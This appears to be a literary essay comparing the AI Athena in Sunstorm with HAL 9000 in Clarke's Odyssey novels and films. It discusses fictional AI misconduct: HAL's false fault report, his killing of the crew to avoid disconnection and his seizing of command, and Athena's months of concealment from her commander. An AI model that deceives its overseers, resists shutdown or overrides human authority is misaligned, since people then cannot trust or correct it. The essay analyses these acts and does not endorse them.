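The Spacers, the humans who live beyond Earth, might well have objected to giving up a thinly settled planet to save a crowded one. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Firstborn*, Earth and the Spacers already distrust each other, and the Spacers are losing their sense that Earth is home. People on Earth may see the sacrifice as simply saving more lives, but Spacers could reasonably see it as Earth saving itself at their expense.

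The last Martian had even less information. She received a set of burning shapes, and she may not have known that crushing her Eye would destroy the other Mars, where her species had once lived and died.

That other Mars also had life. In chapter 45 of *Sunstorm*, the sunstorm brings the first rain there in a billion years, and Helena Umfraville, an astronaut about to die because her rover has failed, sees a green plant the size of her thumb push up through the dust. She has already accepted that her body should freeze solid inside its suit so that her microbes cannot contaminate any life the planet might have. Five years later, explorers are finding traces of native life all over Mars, life that the duty to preserve Legal Persons would not have covered.

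## How Athena compares with HAL 9000

HAL 9000 runs the spaceship *Discovery* on a voyage to Saturn. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three others are in hibernation. HAL and the three sleepers know that the ship is going to look for the aliens who left a black monolith on the Moon, but this is kept from Bowman and Poole because they will be on television in the first weeks of the flight and might give it away.

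In chapter 27 of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Clarke explains that hiding the truth gives HAL a feeling that in a human being would be guilt. HAL starts to make mistakes, and would deny making them. He reports that part of the ship's antenna, which Earth uses to monitor his performance, is about to fail, though nothing is wrong with it. When the humans threaten to disconnect him, he takes disconnection to be death, because he has never slept and doesn't know that one can wake up again. He kills Poole with a space pod. When Bowman begins to wake the hibernating crew members, HAL opens the airlocks and kills them too.

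Events differ in Stanley Kubrick's film, which was developed alongside the novel. The ship is heading for Jupiter, HAL learns by lip-reading of the plan to disconnect him, and he switches off the sleepers' life support while Bowman is outside trying to recover Poole. The film also leaves HAL's motives much less clear.

In Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two*, HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, revives him about a decade later. In chapter 26, Heywood Floyd, who helped plan the original mission, passes on Chandra's diagnosis in a secret memo. HAL's purpose was to process information "without distortion or concealment", but his orders made him conceal things from the men he worked with. Floyd calls HAL's false fault report a direct lie. The account in *2001* is gentler, because HAL would never admit, even to himself, that he was trying to break the link with Earth. Floyd also leaves out HAL's fear of disconnection,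 and can only guess that HAL saw killing the crew as the way out.

### The borrowed lines

*Sunstorm* links Athena to HAL by basing her first words on his last in the novel *2001*. When Siobhan switches her on in chapter 32, Athena greets Bud by name, gives her own, and says, "I am ready for my first lesson." HAL says almost the same thing to Chandra in chapter 28 of *2001*, in a slow, dead voice, while Bowman is pulling out HAL's memory. By then HAL's mind has slipped back to his first day. Readers who recognise the words will expect trouble from Athena, and for a while she seems likely to cause it.

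The other line comes less than half an hour before her death, when she tells Bud that she has always had "the greatest enthusiasm for the mission". HAL mentions his enthusiasm twice in *2001*, first while refusing to give up control of the ship and then while pleading with Bowman to stop taking his mind apart. He brings it up again in *2010*, moments after Chandra has revived him. Both times in *2001* he is trying to stay switched on, whereas Athena isn't trying to save herself.

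A less obvious parallel is how the two minds end. Bowman can't cut HAL's power because the ship can't function without him, so he has to remove HAL's higher functions and leave the automatic ones running. Athena willingly makes the same separation in advance by leaving the shield able to run for a few minutes without her mind.

Both also want company. In the middle of reciting square roots, HAL asks, "Dave - are you still there?" Bowman has not spoken to him since entering the chamber, and he doesn't answer. Yet he finds disconnecting HAL harder than he expected, and thinks he is destroying the only other conscious creature in his universe. Athena asks Bud to talk to her, and he does.

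### Point by point

| | HAL in *2001* | Athena in *Sunstorm* |
|---|---|---|
| Where the secret comes from | Mission planners tell him and order him to keep it | She works it out herself, and nobody orders her to keep it |
| What it is | The real purpose of the voyage | The particle storm, and her plan for stopping it |
| Who else knows | The planners and the three sleepers | Aristotle and Thales |
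| Outward signs | Mistakes in his work | Jokes, flirting and a need for praise |
| What the checks show | The antenna part he condemned is sound | Nothing wrong |
| What the machine fears | That the crew will disconnect him | That Bud will stop her from dying |
| Who pays | Poole, the three sleepers and HAL | Athena, and perhaps people whom a warning would have helped |
| What the humans do | Bowman disconnects him | Bud forgives her and stays with her |

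The first row makes Athena look freer than she is. In chapter 47 of *Sunstorm*, the narrator blames her troubles on a conflict between "deep-buried ethical parameters". Her makers must have put those parameters there, so in a loose sense humans set up her conflict as well as HAL's, though her makers did so unknowingly. HAL's planners knew exactly what they were asking him to hide, and Floyd says in his memo that he objected to the policy but someone higher up overruled him.

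Another difference is that HAL lies for other people's reasons, since security and the national interest mean nothing to him. Athena worked out her own reasons for secrecy and is still ready to defend them when Bud asks. HAL's problem would have been much easier to solve, though, because a single message from Earth could have released him from his orders. In chapter 30, after HAL is dead, Floyd tells Bowman the whole story in one transmission, and Bowman is so amazed that he almost forgets the trouble he is in. Nothing suggests that Bowman would have done his job worse if he had known from the start.

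HAL makes a mistake in his work, but his manner hardly changes. After killing Poole, he remarks that it is too bad about Frank, who was "an excellent crew member". Athena works perfectly, but her manner gives Bud the impression that she is lying. HAL is easier to catch because Bowman can test the antenna part and find that HAL was wrong about it, while Bud has only his impression and nothing similar to test.

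Bud is certainly kinder than Bowman, but he has an easier decision to make. By the time he learns the truth, Athena has killed nobody and is offering to save everyone. Bowman has just lost four colleagues, and Floyd is surely right to tell him afterwards that he did exactly the right thing. Before these decisions, the two men behave more alike than the last row suggests. Each depends for his life on a machine he is afraid of upsetting. Bowman feels he is "walking on eggs" when he talks to HAL, and Bud has learned to weigh his answers to Athena.

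### Opposite or repetition?

Athena can be read as HAL's opposite, a cooperative machine that people can trust with their lives, or as a machine with HAL's fault whose story turns out better. Discussion of the two characters together is hard to find outside reviews, and Langford gives the comparison only two sentences. He calls this part of the plot a "thematic echo and inverted echo" of *2001*, then mentions Athena's concealment and her self-sacrifice. He doesn't explain which part is which, but the concealment is presumably the echo and the sacrifice the inversion. If so, his description supports both readings, though the word "echo" counts against seeing Athena as simply HAL's opposite.

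The main argument for calling them opposites is that HAL kills four people to stay alive, while Athena gives her life to save billions. This reading also fits the lines she borrows from him, since she starts from HAL's last words and uses his plea for survival as a farewell.

But this reading barely accounts for the three months in which she lied to her commander. It also makes HAL more selfish than he is in Clarke's novel. Completing his programme is "the only reason for his existence", and once the crew are dead he means to carry on with the mission alone. He believes the mission needs him, so he never has to choose between it and his life, as Athena does when she chooses the mission. HAL might have made the same choice, but the events of *2001* don't show whether he would have.

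The best evidence that Athena repeats HAL's fault is how each treats the man in charge. Bowman, upset because HAL has just killed his friend, demands manual control of the hibernation units. HAL tells him that he is badly upset and should take a stress pill. HAL then quotes a rule that puts the computer in command if the crew are dead or incapacitated, and says that Bowman is in no condition to use his authority "intelligently".

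Like HAL, Athena judges a human's fitness to command without letting him answer, when she keeps the decision from Bud out of concern about his feelings. But she never refuses an order, and she has much better grounds for worrying about Bud than HAL has for worrying about Bowman. She also overrules Bud by keeping quiet, which is morally very different from HAL's use of force.

This reading leaves out why Athena doesn't break down. If lying to colleagues is enough to drive an honest machine mad, as Floyd implies in his memo, then three months of lying to Bud ought to have done more than make her skittish. It may help that she believes in her secret. The narrator of *2001* suggests another reason. HAL's guilt was "still a relatively minor problem", and he might have coped with it, as most people cope with their neuroses, if nobody had threatened to disconnect him.

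Nobody threatens Athena, because nobody can replace her. She may be close to what HAL would have become if the crew had been unable to switch him off: odd, secretive and very good at his work. That guess isn't entirely fair to Bowman and Poole, who had good reason to stop trusting a computer that controlled their air supply and was making mistakes.

The closest Athena comes to being threatened is when Bud might forbid her plan. He doesn't, so neither he nor the reader finds out what she would have done if he had. HAL kills when his commander openly opposes him, but Athena never faces such opposition, so the contrast between her good behaviour and his conduct is weaker than it first appears.

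On balance, the reading in which Athena repeats HAL's fault explains more of the novel, because it covers the months before the storm as well as the last half hour. But it needs correcting, because that fault alone was probably never enough to turn HAL into a killer.

### Which HAL?

The HAL whom Chandra revives in *2010* is much more like Athena than the HAL of *2001* is. He says that he enjoys working with human beings. When he learns that they are leaving, he objects that the time lag will make it hard to consult them. Walter Curnow, the engineer sitting beside Chandra, begins to think that HAL is lonely.

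In chapter 47 of Clarke's novel, the crew are about to use *Discovery* as a booster for their own ship, the *Leonov*. HAL will burn all of *Discovery*'s fuel to start them on their way home, and they will then leave him behind. They are hurrying because of a mysterious warning to get away from Jupiter. With eight minutes to go, HAL offers to stop the countdown because more than a million black monoliths have appeared on the planet's night side. His offer is reasonable, since his orders are to study anything near Jupiter that might be connected with intelligence. Floyd, who wrote those orders, now wishes he could delete them.

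What happens next is uncomfortably like the mistake that caused the first disaster. Over a private line, Floyd tells Chandra to persuade HAL by praising his scientific enthusiasm. HAL asks for the reasons for leaving, in order of importance, but Chandra says there is no time and promises to explain later. HAL falls silent and misses the one-minute announcement. Curnow is reaching for a cut-off switch that Floyd has kept secret from Chandra when the engines fire.

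Earlier, in chapter 25, Floyd had promised the crew that HAL's breakdown could never happen again, because it came from the difficulty of explaining security to a computer. "Or to human beings," Curnow muttered. The countdown tends to support Curnow's point, since HAL is again working for people who are hiding something from him, though this time he does what they ask.

In the novel, HAL fires the engines on trust, before anyone has given him the full reasons. In Peter Hyams's 1984 film of *2010*, however, Chandra tells HAL during the countdown that the crew will die if they stay and that *Discovery* may be destroyed if they go. HAL thanks him for telling the truth and carries on. The film is closer to Athena's death, since both machines know what they are giving up and accept it, and each has a last conversation with the person who matters most to them. But Chandra is honest with HAL while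 HAL can still refuse, whereas Athena gives Bud no useful chance to do so.

Athena reverses the ending of *2001*, but Clarke had begun to do that with HAL in *2010*, published in 1982, more than twenty years before *Sunstorm*. There he put most of the blame for HAL's crimes on the people who gave him his orders, and gave HAL a second mission, in which he behaves well. So even if Clarke invented Athena, her devotion to her crew can't reflect a late change in his view of thinking machines.

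By *3001: The Final Odyssey* (1997), HAL and Bowman have merged into a digital being called Halman. Halman smuggles a computer virus into a monolith to save humanity, but is infected with the same virus and ends up in a sealed vault on the Moon.
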